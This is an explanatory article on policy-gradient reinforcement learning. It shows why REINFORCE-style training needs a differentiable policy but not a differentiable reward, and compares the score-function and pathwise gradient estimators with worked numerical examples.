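# Why policy-gradient reinforcement learning needs no differentiable reward

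## Background: policies, ratings and derivatives

Policy-gradient methods are a family of algorithms for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a model improves by trial and error. The model produces an output, a person or program rates it with a number, and the algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rated outputs more probable. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) describes the theorem behind these methods as central to the board-game system AlphaGo and to work on robotic control. Developers of language models also use reinforcement learning, after first training a model on a large body of text. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), they usually use policy gradients for this.

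The rating often comes from a source with no formula, such as a person's opinion or the result of a game. It does not need a derivative, although many newcomers conclude that it does because the adjustment uses calculus. Understanding why no derivative is needed takes a few ideas from calculus and one from probability.

### Derivatives and known right answers

A derivative measures how fast one quantity changes when another changes a little. If raising a setting by 0.01 raises the result by 0.03, the derivative at that point is about 3. A neural network has millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and θ usually stands for all of them together. The gradient is the list of derivatives of one result with respect to every parameter. Gradient ascent computes the gradient, moves each parameter a small step in the direction that raises the result, and repeats. Gradient descent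 does the same but moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the result.

Backpropagation makes this practical by computing all the derivatives in a single pass backwards through the network, layer by layer. It uses the chain rule. If a affects b and b affects c, the derivative of c with respect to a is the product of the two separate derivatives. If any step between the parameters and the final result has no derivative, a factor is missing and ordinary backpropagation cannot compute the product. Most of the confusion about rewards starts from this correct observation.

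Supervised learning avoids the difficulty because its training examples come with the right answers. Wolfe's *Basics of Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* describes the training loop: take a batch of labelled examples, predict the labels, compute a loss (a number for how wrong the predictions are), backpropagate, and update the parameters. For classification, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. If a network is given a handwritten 3 and assigns the label "3" a probability of 0.60, the loss is 0.511. A slight change in the parameters that raises the probability to 0.61 lowers the loss to 0.494. Small changes in the parameters produce small changes in the loss, so there is always a slope to follow.

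Accuracy, which is what people usually care about, is much less suited to gradient descent. *Policy Gradient*, Grosse's slides for the University of Toronto course CSC321, illustrates this with digit recognition. Accuracy on a single image is 1 if the network's top guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the example above, it is 1 at a probability of 0.60 and still 1 at 0.61. Nearly every small change leaves it at 1, but it drops to 0 when another digit overtakes the 3. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere and does not exist at the jump. Gradient descent "completely fails" on a cost like this. The traditional remedy is to train on a smooth surrogate such as cross-entropy and expect accuracy to improve as well, but computing cross-entropy requires the correct label.

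### Tasks that come only with a rating

For many tasks, nobody has the correct label. A user might ask an assistant for help with an awkward letter and rate the reply four out of five, but there is no ideal letter to compare it with. A program written by a model either passes or fails its unit tests (small automatic checks of what the code does). *Learning Through Exploration*, a lecture script for a Boston University course on reinforcement learning, gives the example of a player who makes 200 moves and then learns that the game is lost, but not which move was the mistake.

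The feedback in these cases is a single number for an existing output. It gives no information about the score a slightly different output would have received. The source of the score can't be differentiated either. As Wolfe points out, backpropagating through a human score would require the derivative of a person's subjective judgement.

The Boston script distinguishes two obstacles that are easy to confuse. The first is the environment, which turns an output into a rating through, for example, the rules of a game, an opponent or physics. A programmer can differentiate a loss function because they wrote it, but the environment is external and opaque. The second obstacle is sampling. The model draws one output at random from the many it might have produced, and the rating applies only to that output, whereas cross-entropy uses the network's probabilities directly, without sampling. Replacing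 the environment with a differentiable formula would not remove the sampling.

### Policy, reward and expected reward

A policy is a model with adjustable parameters that assigns a probability to each possible output, such as a move, an image or an answer, and samples from those probabilities. A language model is a policy. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), draws one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens.

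The reward, R(y), is the number that a person, a program, a game result or another model gives to a sampled output y. When the number comes from human preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When it comes from an automatic checker, which might compare a mathematics answer with the known solution, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A black-box reward is one that returns a value when queried but no derivative. In *Policy Gradient (REINFORCE)*, the notes for Stanford's machine-learning course CS229, Ma assumes only that the learner can query the reward at a given state and action, and need not know its analytical form.

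One reply's reward depends partly on luck, since the same policy might have produced a better or worse reply to the same question. Training therefore aims at the expected reward, the average over the policy's own random outputs:

J(θ) = E[R(y)] = Σ π_θ(y) · R(y)

Here π_θ(y) is the probability that the policy with parameters θ produces y, and the sum runs over all possible outputs. For a language model, the objective also averages over the prompts that users might send, as in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025). θ appears only in the probabilities, since R(y) is a fixed number for each output.

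### Why the average is smooth when the reward jumps

Take a policy with only two possible answers, A and B, and let p be the probability of A. Then

J = p · R(A) + (1 − p) · R(B)

Suppose A passes a test and earns 1, while B fails and earns 0. There is no answer halfway between A and B, so the reward can't change gradually as one answer turns into the other. Yet when the probability p of A rises from 0.60 to 0.61, the expected reward J also rises from 0.60 to 0.61. With R(A) = 7 and R(B) = −50, the same change in p raises J from −15.8 to −15.23. For any two rewards, the graph of J against p is a straight line with slope R(A) − R(B).

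In a neural network p is itself a smooth function of the parameters. A common choice with a single parameter is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and whose derivative is p(1 − p). The chain rule then gives

dJ/dθ = p(1 − p) · (R(A) − R(B))

At θ = 0 the two answers are equally likely. With rewards of 1 and 0, the derivative of the expected reward is 0.25, so increasing θ slightly increases the expected reward. The calculation differentiates the probability and treats the rewards as constants.

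Gradient ascent works here because the policy is random. A deterministic rule for the same problem, which outputs A whenever θ is above zero and B otherwise, has an average reward of 0 for every negative θ and 1 for every positive θ. The gradient is therefore zero on both sides of the jump, and gradient ascent has no direction to follow. The University of Washington's *Policy Gradient Methods* notes that with discrete actions and a deterministic policy, an infinitesimal change in the parameters can alter the behaviour drastically, while stochastic policies "smooth out" the problem. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) add that in a decision problem where the learner observes everything relevant, some deterministic policy is always among the best. In such problems, randomness makes learning by gradient possible but isn't needed for the best performance.

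The same move gives the accuracy example a usable derivative, which it lacked when the network always gave its top guess. Grosse recasts digit recognition as reinforcement learning. The policy sees an image, samples a digit, and earns 1 if the digit is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its expected reward on the handwritten 3 is the probability of sampling a 3, so it rises from 0.60 to 0.61 when that probability does. Grosse tells students that nobody would train a digit classifier this way, since the labels are available. The exercise is useful because it compares the two kinds of training on one task.

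With more than two outputs, J is the same kind of weighted sum with more terms. Outputs can also vary continuously. For example, a robot might throw a ball at a line and earn 1 if the ball lands beyond it and 0 if it falls short. The robot aims a distance θ beyond the line, and its throws scatter around the aim in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reward jumps from 0 to 1 at the line, but the expected reward, which is the chance of clearing the line, rises only from 0.50 when the robot aims at the line to about 0.54 when it aims 0.1 beyond. Mohamed and colleagues give a similar example from experimental design, where a new design scores 1 if it beats the best one so far and 0 otherwise, and the researcher wants the gradient of the probability of an improvement.

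In a real system, the sum over all replies is too large to compute. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible replies of 100 tokens, so a trainer can only sample some of them and look at their rewards. Averaging those rewards estimates J, but estimating the gradient of J from them also requires a short identity about the derivative of a logarithm.

### Three forms of the confusion

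GRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm for language models, trains a model using gradients but accepts rewards as crude as the length of a reply. A practitioner's blog post, *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Non-Differentiable Human Feedback + RL*, presents this as a puzzle, since anyone who has just learned the chain rule is likely to think that backpropagation requires a differentiable reward. The tutorial *Policy Gradient Estimation* (2021) describes the immediate problem in similar terms. Backpropagation needs some gradient to start from, and there is no direct way to compute the gradient of the reward with respect to the model's actions.

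Some of the research literature encourages the mistake. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), a widely known paper on training language models from human preferences without reinforcement learning, describes the standard objective as expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. It says that because language is discrete, "this objective is not differentiable". *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024) repeats the remark and specifies that the objective is not differentiable with respect to the policy. Read literally, this is wrong. The objective is an average over the policy's outputs, like J in the two-answer example, and both it and the penalty vary smoothly with the probabilities. But the path from the parameters through one particular sampled word to that word's reward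 has no ordinary derivative. Both papers are probably using loose shorthand for this, and it does not affect their results, but a newcomer who takes the remark literally will wonder how gradient training can work at all. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) states more clearly that the reward does not need to be differentiable, so any type of reward function can be used.

Developers train neural networks called reward models to predict human ratings or preferences. They do this because people cannot rate every text a model generates during training, not because a network has derivatives and a person does not. Ji and colleagues likewise describe the reward model as a surrogate for expensive human labelling. In April 2023, DeltaIV, a user of the question-and-answer site AI Stack Exchange, asked why developers use PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, when the reward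 model is differentiable and takes little compute to run, so plain gradient descent ought to be enough. The reply said that the reward model is there to replace human raters, and that passing a gradient back through it to the generator is difficult in any case because text is discrete. Developers do use the reward model's derivatives while fitting it to the human ratings, but they then freeze it, and in standard RLHF the policy's training uses only its output, a number. Some methods do differentiate through the reward, but they also need a way around the sampling step.

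Policy-gradient methods need a differentiable policy, even though the reward need not be differentiable. REINFORCE, the earliest policy-gradient algorithm, works with discontinuous rewards and physics, but Grosse notes that it requires a differentiable network because it computes the derivative of each action's log-probability. Ma also states in the Stanford notes that REINFORCE applies only to a randomised policy. Evolution strategies, a related family of methods, randomise the network's parameters instead of its actions, so the network itself can be discontinuous. The version on Grosse's slides still differentiates the probability distribution from which it draws the parameters.

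## The proof that only the policy has to be differentiable

The expected reward J has a gradient even when the reward is discontinuous, but computing it exactly would require summing over too many outputs. Without differentiating the reward, we can rewrite the gradient as an average over the policy's samples, which a trainer can estimate from a few outputs and their rewards.

### The derivation

Start from the definition of expected reward:

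J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y) · R(y)

Now take the gradient with respect to θ, written ∇. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so the calculation can take one output at a time. A change in θ alters how often the policy produces y, but it does not alter the rating that y receives once it exists. R(y) is therefore a constant multiplier, like the 7 in 7x, and stays outside the derivative:

∇J(θ) = Σ R(y) · ∇π_θ(y)

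This step removes the need for a differentiable reward. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992), which introduced REINFORCE, justifies it by noting that the network's weights have no further influence on the reward once the output has a definite value. Heidelberg University's *Taming Wild Reward Functions* applies the same step to language tasks such as translation, where the reward may come from users or from BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a reference translation. Neither reward is differentiable, but the step requires only its value.

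The new sum still runs over every possible output, and it is not yet an average, because ∇π_θ(y) is not a probability. The rule for differentiating a logarithm solves this. The derivative of log p is ∇p / p, so ∇p = p · ∇log p. Substituting this gives

∇J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y) · R(y) · ∇log π_θ(y)

Each term now contains the probability of its own output as a factor, so the sum is an average over the policy's outputs:

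∇J(θ) = E[R(y) · ∇log π_θ(y)]

Statisticians call ∇log π_θ(y) the score function, where "score" does not refer to the reward. It has one number per parameter, and moving the parameters slightly in its direction makes y more probable. To estimate the gradient, a trainer samples outputs, multiplies each output's score function by its reward, and averages the results. This is the score-function estimator. It is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated sampling equals the true gradient, even if each estimate uses only one sample. For continuous outputs, such as the landing point of a throw, a probability density replaces the probability and an integral replaces the sum.

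### A worked example

In the two-answer policy, the probability of A is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Suppose p is 0.2, which corresponds to θ of about −1.39, and a person rates A at 7 and B at 3. The derivative of A's log-probability, log p, with respect to θ is 1 − p, or 0.8. The derivative of B's log-probability, log(1 − p), is −p, or −0.2.

| Sampled answer | Probability | Rating | Score function | Rating × score function |
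|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 7 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| B | 0.8 | 3 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

The average contribution is 0.2 × 5.6 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0.64. The direct formula for the gradient, p(1 − p) · (R(A) − R(B)), also gives 0.16 × 4 = 0.64. Raising θ by 0.01 raises p from 0.2 to about 0.2016 and the expected rating from 3.8 to about 3.8064, which is again a slope of about 0.64.

A sample of B contributes −0.6, which lowers θ and makes the worse answer more likely. B is also sampled four times as often as A, but the average still favours A because the score function divides by the probability, so a sample of A changes θ four times as much per point of rating. Multiplying each answer's probability by its score function gives 0.16 for A and −0.16 for B. These sum to zero, as they do for any policy, because probabilities add up to 1. If both answers earned a 5, their contributions of 4 and −1 would cancel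 on average, leaving θ with no net change. Mohamed and colleagues express this by writing the gradient as the covariance between the reward and the score function, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. No single sample gives 0.64, so estimates from a few samples vary widely around the true value.

The same calculation works for the ball-throwing robot. Because its throws have a standard deviation of 1, the score function is the landing point minus the aim. If the robot aims exactly at the line, half of its throws fall short, get a reward of 0 and contribute nothing. Each of the others contributes its distance past the line. The average over all throws is about 0.40, which matches the rise in expected reward from 0.50 to about 0.54 when the robot moves its aim by 0.1.

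### Replies, games and unknown dynamics

The probability of a language model's reply is a product over its tokens, and a logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log π_θ(y) = log π_θ(y₁) + log π_θ(y₂ | y₁) + log π_θ(y₃ | y₁, y₂) + …

The score function of the whole reply is therefore the sum of the score functions of its tokens. The reply's single reward multiplies all of them, including those of tokens that had nothing to do with the rating. The gradient estimate is still correct on average, but learning can be slow. Williams proved the same result for a network that acts over several time steps and receives one reward at the end. Learning was especially slow in his simulations of this setting, and he attributed this to the method spreading credit or blame evenly over all the earlier steps.

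In a game or a robot task, an environment responds to each action. Call the situation at time t the state s_t and the policy's choice the action a_t. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, write the probability of a whole sequence τ of states and actions as

P(τ) = P(s₀) · Π π_θ(a_t | s_t) · P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

where Π denotes a product over all time steps. The terms P(s₀) and P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) describe the starting position and the environment's response, which might be an opponent's reply or the motion of a robot arm. After taking the logarithm, these become separate terms in a sum. They do not contain θ, so their derivatives are zero, and what remains is

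∇log P(τ) = Σ ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

A trainer therefore doesn't need to know the rules of the environment, let alone differentiate them. The environment still affects the gradient through the samples, because it determines which states the policy reaches and what reward it earns. The two obstacles in the Boston lecture script are the opaque environment and the random draw. The proof removes the environment from the derivative and uses the random draw to estimate the average.

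### Ratings that vary at random

Two people may rate the same answer differently, and one person's rating may change from day to day. Suppose raters give A a 6 half the time and an 8 the other half. Samples of A then contribute 4.8 or 6.4, which average to the same 5.6 as before. In general, the estimator stays unbiased if the ratings of each output y average R(y) and the parameters affect the ratings only by changing which y is sampled. Williams allows the task, the network's output and the reward for a given output to be random, but assumes that the environment's randomness follows the same distribution throughout training.

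Averaging does not correct a systematic error. If raters on average give B an 8 when it deserves a 3, the estimator converges on 0.16 × (7 − 8) = −0.16, and training favours B. That value is an accurate gradient of the ratings people gave. A reward model that overrates B by the same amount has the same effect.

### Backpropagation through the policy

A network's score function has one entry for each of its parameters, and backpropagation computes them all. Programmers usually arrange this by writing a surrogate loss, a formula whose only purpose is to have the right derivative. In outline, one training step looks like this:

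```
y = policy.sample(prompt)          # draw an output at random
r = rate(y)                        # get a number from any source
loss = -r * policy.log_prob(y)     # treat r as a constant
loss.backward()                    # backpropagate through the policy
optimizer.step()                   # adjust the parameters
```

The function `rate` could run a program's unit tests or wait for a person to type a number. The minus sign is there because standard optimisers minimise.

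If the policy in the example samples A, the loss is −7 × log 0.2, or about 11.27. Leaving the minus sign aside, backpropagation multiplies the derivative of log p with respect to p, which is 1/0.2 = 5, by the derivative of p with respect to θ, which is 0.16. The product is the score function, 0.8, and multiplying it by the constant 7 gives 5.6. In a deep network, θ would be the output of the last layer, and the chain rule would continue back through the earlier layers. The calculation needs no derivative of the reward, because the chain runs from the log-probability to the parameters and the reward only scales the result.

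The surrogate loss is the cross-entropy loss of supervised learning multiplied by the rating r, with the sampled output in place of the correct label. Williams described the procedure in 1992 for networks with random output units and ordinary hidden layers. The trainer inserts (y − p)/(p(1 − p)) at the output, where y is 1 or 0, and then runs the standard backward pass. For answer A, this factor is 0.8/0.16 = 5, the same as above.

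*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) proves a general version for calculations that mix random and deterministic steps in any arrangement. Differentiating the surrogate gives an unbiased gradient estimate, which standard automatic differentiation software can compute. Diagrams of the method in *Backprop-Q* (2018) mark the reward with a "stop-gradient" arrow, meaning that its value passes forward into the surrogate but no derivative passes back.

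The value of the surrogate loss does not measure performance. In the 7-and-3 example, it is 11.27 when the policy samples the better answer and 0.67 when it samples the worse one. The loss is also designed to be differentiated only once. *DiCE* (2018) explains that treating sampled costs as fixed numbers removes their dependence on the parameters. Differentiating reward times log-probability twice in the example gives −0.61 on average, whereas the true second derivative of J is about 0.38. This error does not affect ordinary policy-gradient training, which needs only the first derivative.

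### What the proof assumes

The policy has to sample its outputs. If p(A) were exactly 0, the policy would never produce A and nobody would rate it. The logistic formula keeps p(A) above 0, but learning almost stops when p(A) gets very small. At p(A) = 0.0001, the gradient in the example is only 0.0004.

The samples must also come from the current policy, because the average in the proof is over that policy's outputs. If the trainer reuses answers from an older version for which p(A) was 0.5, but uses the current score functions, the gradient estimates average 0.5 × 5.6 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 2.5 instead of 0.64. *Likelihood Ratio Gradient Estimation* (Glynn, 1987) shows how to correct for this by multiplying each sample by a likelihood ratio, its probability under the current parameters divided by its probability under those that produced it. Here the ratios are 0.4 for A and 1.6 for B, and the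 corrected average is 0.64 again. The correction becomes unreliable over many steps, because the variance of the ratio generally grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Besides a differentiable log-probability, the proof requires a set of possible outputs that does not change with the parameters. Mohamed and colleagues give an example that violates this condition. A policy draws a number uniformly between 0 and θ, and its reward is the number itself. The expected reward is θ/2, so the true gradient is 1/2. The density is 1/θ throughout the range, so the score function is −1/θ for every sample, and the estimator averages (θ/2) × (−1/θ) = −1/2. The sign is wrong, and more samples do not correct it. Raising θ lowers the density of every number already in the range, and the improvement comes entirely from new numbers just above the old limit, which the policy could not sample before. Language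 models normally avoid this problem because they give every token some probability. The problem can return if the trainer samples only from, say, the 50 most probable tokens, since that set changes during training.

Moving the derivative inside the sum is always valid for a finite number of outputs. For infinitely many or continuous outputs, Mohamed and colleagues require that reward times probability have a finite integral, and that the size of R(y) · ∇π_θ(y) stay below a function of y that has a finite integral and is the same for all θ. They expect these conditions to hold in most machine-learning applications, where the usual distributions are smooth in their parameters.

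Finally, the step that treats R(y) as a constant fails if the reward contains the parameters directly. In the simulated queues that Glynn studied, θ could be the speed of a server, and a faster server might cost more to run however many customers arrive. His derivation therefore includes a second term:

∇J(θ) = E[R_θ(y) · ∇log π_θ(y)] + E[∇R_θ(y)]

In the second term, y stays fixed and the derivative acts on the explicit θ in the reward. The general surrogate loss contains a matching term for rewards that depend directly on θ. Language-model training often uses such a reward, because trainers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty for an output y is β · log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)), where π_ref is the starting model and β sets the strength. Its direct derivative is β times the score function, which averages to zero, so the second term does too.

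### Noise on the parameters

Evolution strategies, which randomise the parameters instead of the outputs, use the same identity. The trainer draws the network's parameters w from a bell curve with centre μ and standard deviation σ, runs the resulting network without further randomness, and records its reward F(w). In terms of the proof, w is now the sampled output and μ is the quantity to adjust. Williams derived the score function of a bell curve for single units that produce random numbers. Applied to parameters, it is (w − μ)/σ², which gives

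∇J(μ) = E[F(w) · (w − μ)/σ²]

The formula differentiates only the bell curve, so the network can contain jumps. For example, the deterministic rule on which ordinary gradient ascent failed gives a reward of 1 when its parameter is above zero and 0 otherwise. With the centre at −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, about 31% of draws are above zero, so the average reward is 0.31. The formula gives a gradient of 0.35, and moving the centre to −0.4 raises the average reward to about 0.34. *Evolvability ES* (2019), a paper on evolution strategies, builds on the same score-function estimator and surrogate losses.

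The method has two drawbacks. J(μ) is now the average reward of many slightly different networks, not the reward of the network with parameters μ. The gradient estimate is also noisy for large networks, because the score function has a random entry for every parameter and the same reward multiplies them all.

### From queueing simulations to neural networks

The identity is older than its use in neural networks. Mohamed and colleagues trace it to several groups working independently in the 1960s. Miller used it in 1967 to design stable nuclear reactors, and Rubinstein developed it in 1969 for optimisation by random sampling. Researchers who simulated queues and computer systems returned to it in the 1980s. Reiman and Weiss presented it as a new way to differentiate averages in *Sensitivity Analysis Via Likelihood Ratios* (1986), and Glynn and Rubinstein published variants the same year.

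*Likelihood Ratio Gradient Estimation for Stochastic Systems* (Glynn, 1990) gives a later example of these problems. A computer's processor sends jobs to two devices of different speeds, with a fraction θ going to the first. The designer wants to choose θ to minimise the average time a job spends in the system. That time is hard to calculate, but a simulation can measure it. The problem closely resembles the choice between A and B, with θ in place of the probability p and the measured time in place of the rating.

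Williams brought the method to neural networks that learn from rewards. REINFORCE is an acronym for his update rule, "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is the step size, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus a baseline (a reference value that reduces noise), and the characteristic eligibility is the score function. He proved in Theorem 1 that the angle between the average update and the gradient of expected reward is never more than 90 degrees. If every step size is positive, the two are at right angles only where the gradient is zero. If all the step sizes are equal, the average update is exactly the step size times the gradient.

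The theorem does not guarantee that training converges, let alone to the best policy. In the 7-and-3 example without a baseline, both ratings are positive, so every update makes the sampled answer more likely. The average update favours A, but an unlucky run of B's can push p(A) so low that A stops appearing. Williams points out that a single unit of this kind can converge on the worse output when rewards are always positive, and that a baseline between the two rewards makes every update favour the better output. He had no general convergence theory and relied on simulations, in which REINFORCE was usually very slow even when it succeeded.

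Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999) proved the policy gradient theorem for tasks with many steps in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. The theorem uses the action value Q(s, a), the average total reward that follows if the policy takes action a in state s and then continues as usual. The gradient is an average of Q(s, a) · ∇log π_θ(a | s) over the states and actions that the policy visits. Q changes with the parameters, since later actions come from the same policy, but the formula contains no derivative of Q. A trainer can therefore replace the raw reward with a learned estimate of Q. Sutton and colleagues also proved that one version of this procedure converges to a locally optimal policy, meaning one that no small change improves. Their proof holds for any differentiable function approximator, so the networks that represent the policy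 and its values must be differentiable, but the reward need not be.

### A recent version for right and wrong answers

Yang, Du and colleagues (2026) state the result for rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, which make the expected reward equal to the model's expected accuracy. Theorem 4.1 in their paper on *GradAlign*, a method for choosing which problems to train a language model on, establishes that the policy-gradient estimator is unbiased for the gradient of this expected accuracy.

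The theorem assumes that the current policy generates the answers and that the advantage, the reward minus a baseline, is unbiased and has not been rescaled. It also leaves out the penalty for drifting from the starting model and clipping, which limits how strongly one update can change the policy's probabilities. GRPO, which Yang and colleagues use for training, does not meet all of these assumptions. It generates k answers to each problem and subtracts their mean reward from each answer's reward. Because the mean includes the answer's own reward, the average gradient is multiplied by 1 − 1/k, a reduction of about 6% for 16 answers, but its direction does not change.

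GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the k rewards. Yang and colleagues prove that when each reward is 0 or 1, this preserves the average direction for each problem. But the amount of rescaling depends on how often the model solves the problem, so the combined direction over a batch of problems can shift.

With more than two reward values, even the direction of the update for a single problem can change. Their counterexample has three equally likely answers with rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and GRPO samples two at a time. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. The true gradient makes the middle answer less likely, since its reward of 1 is below the average of 4/3. The average GRPO update has a zero entry for the middle answer and only makes the best answer more likely and the worst less likely.

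## Differentiating through the reward, and when that is possible

The score-function estimator does not use the gradient of the reward, even when the reward is differentiable. The pathwise estimator does, and it differentiates through the random draw by separating the randomness from the parameters.

### Moving the noise outside the policy

A simulation of the ball-throwing robot could draw each landing point from a bell curve centred on the aim, θ, with a standard deviation of 1. Alternatively, it could draw an error ε from a bell curve centred on 0 with the same standard deviation and add it to the aim, so that y = θ + ε. Both methods give the same distribution of landing points, but in the second the random part, ε, does not depend on θ. For a fixed ε, moving the aim by 0.1 moves the landing point by 0.1.

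In general, write the output as y = g(θ, ε), where the distribution of ε does not depend on θ. The expected reward is then an average over ε:

J(θ) = E[R(g(θ, ε))]

The parameters now appear inside the reward and nowhere else. If the derivative can move inside the average, the chain rule gives

∇J(θ) = E[R′(y) · ∇g(θ, ε)]

Here R′(y) is the slope of the reward at the output, and ∇g is the rate at which the output changes with the parameters. The trainer draws ε, computes the output and its reward, backpropagates from the reward to the parameters, and averages over several draws. According to Mohamed and colleagues, Ho and Cao introduced this estimator in 1983 under the name infinitesimal perturbation analysis. Williams mentioned it in his 1992 paper as an alternative for bell-curve outputs. Machine-learning researchers usually call it the reparameterisation trick.

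Suppose the robot now has a target 3 units beyond the line, and its reward is minus the squared distance from the target, R(y) = −(y − 3)². If it aims at θ = 1, the true gradient of the expected reward is 4. Since y moves one for one with θ, each pathwise estimate is the slope of the reward, 2(3 − y). Each score-function estimate is the reward times ε.

| Error ε | Landing point y | Reward | Pathwise estimate | Score-function estimate |
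|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −0.5 | −12.25 | 7 | 18.375 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | −6.25 | 5 | 3.125 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −2.25 | 3 | −1.125 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | −0.25 | 1 | −0.375 |

Both columns of estimates average 4 over all possible throws. The pathwise estimates here all have the right sign and vary less, because each one includes the direction in which the reward improves. A score-function estimate includes only the reward of one throw, so finding the direction requires comparing many throws.

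### What the pathwise estimator needs

The trainer must be able to compute R′, so a black-box reward rules out the pathwise estimator, however smooth the reward may be underneath.

The output must also depend on the parameters through a differentiable function g. For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the function is y = μ + σε, with derivatives 1 and ε. Other distributions take more work. Standard software draws from the gamma distribution by proposing values and rejecting some of them, and rejection is not a differentiable step. Mohamed and colleagues describe a way round this for a single continuous variable. Let F(y; θ) be the probability that the output is at most y, and p(y; θ) its density. The sample then moves at the rate

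dy/dθ = −(∂F/∂θ) / p(y; θ)

whichever procedure generated it.

Unlike the score-function estimator, the pathwise estimator does not need the probability of the output. A network that turns random noise into an image may have no computable probability for any particular image, but a trainer can still differentiate the image with respect to the network's parameters. The pathwise estimator also works when the range of possible outputs depends on the parameters. For example, when a policy draws a number uniformly between 0 and θ and receives that number as its reward, the expected reward is θ/2, so the correct gradient is 1/2. The score-function estimator gives −1/2. If the draw is written as y = θu, with u uniform between 0 and 1, the pathwise estimate is u, which averages 1/2.

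In a task with many steps, the derivative has to pass through the environment as well. The robot's action changes its position, which changes its later actions and rewards. The trainer starts at the last step and works backwards with the recursion

λ_t = (effect of state t on the reward at t) + (effect of state t on state t + 1) · λ_{t+1}

where λ_t measures how much the remaining reward would change if the state at time t changed slightly. Both effects include those that pass through the policy's choice of action. The trainer therefore needs the derivatives of the environment, which the score-function estimator does without. Fairbank and Alonso (2011), in *The Local Optimality of Reinforcement Learning by Value Gradients*, accordingly assume that the functions for the environment's motion and reward are known, smooth and deterministic. Where they are unknown, Fairbank and Alonso suggest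 learning a model of them first, as other researchers did to make a helicopter fly upside down. They consider this the easier part of the problem, since recorded flights or movements supply the right answers for supervised learning.

### A reward with a step

The remaining condition concerns moving the derivative inside the average, which is safe for a smooth reward but can fail for one that jumps. Return to the robot's original task, in which a throw earns 1 if y ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, and let it aim one unit short of the line, at θ = −1. About 16% of its throws clear the line. If it aims 0.01 further, the share rises by about 0.0024. The exact slope is the height of the standard normal density one unit from its centre:

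dJ/dθ = e^(−1/2) / √(2π) ≈ 0.242

Every pathwise estimate is 0, however many throws we make. The reward is 0 on one side of the line and 1 on the other, so its slope is zero everywhere except exactly on the line, where a ball lands with probability zero.

The score-function estimate for a throw is the throw's error, ε, if the ball clears the line and 0 if it falls short. About 15.9% of throws clear the line, and their errors are all at least 1 and average about 1.525. The average estimate over all throws is therefore 0.159 × 1.525 ≈ 0.242, which is the true gradient.

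The pathwise calculation loses the gradient because it differentiates each throw's reward before averaging. If the aim instead moves by a finite amount, such as 0.01, about 0.24% of the same throws cross the line and gain 1 each. The change in reward divided by the change in aim is 100 for those throws and 0 for the others, so the average is about 0.24. With a move of 0.001, a tenth as many throws cross, but the ratio for each is 1,000, so the average is still about 0.24. As the move shrinks, the throws that cross become rarer and their ratios grow without limit. Differentiating first shrinks the move to zero for each throw before averaging, so no throws cross and the average is 0.

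Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, use a step reward of this kind to show that pathwise gradients can be biased. They point out that the estimates in such a case are all identical, so their variance is zero. Someone who judged the estimator only by its variance would therefore miss the bias. Physicists often treat the derivative of the step as an infinitely narrow spike. Integrating over the spike analytically does give 0.242, but averaging over samples does not, because no sample lands on the spike.

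Suh and colleagues also state conditions under which each estimator is unbiased for a policy with bell-curve noise. Both estimators need a policy that is continuously differentiable in its parameters, and an environment and reward that grow no faster than some polynomial. Those conditions are enough for the score-function estimator, even if the environment or reward is discontinuous. Their conditions for the pathwise estimator also require a continuously differentiable reward and a locally Lipschitz environment, meaning one whose response has limited steepness around each point.

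A kink in the reward, where the slope changes abruptly but the reward itself doesn't jump, is usually harmless. If the robot's reward is minus the plain distance from the target, −|y − 3|, the slope is 1 before the target and −1 after it, with no derivative at the target itself. The pathwise estimates at θ = 1 still average 0.954, which is correct. Replacing a jump with a steep ramp also makes the average correct, but that average depends on rare, very large estimates, which causes trouble in simulations of collisions and friction.

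### Why the averages agree for smooth rewards

Both estimators target the same gradient, so where both are unbiased their averages must be equal. For additive noise, integration by parts turns one formula into the other. Let ν(ε) be the density of the noise, so that y = θ + ε. The score function is then −ν′(ε)/ν(ε), which for a standard bell curve is simply ε. Multiplying by the reward and averaging cancels the density in the denominator:

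E[R(y) · score function] = −∫ R(θ + ε) · ν′(ε) dε

Integration by parts moves the derivative from the density to the reward and reverses the sign:

−∫ R(θ + ε) · ν′(ε) dε = ∫ R′(θ + ε) · ν(ε) dε = E[R′(y)]

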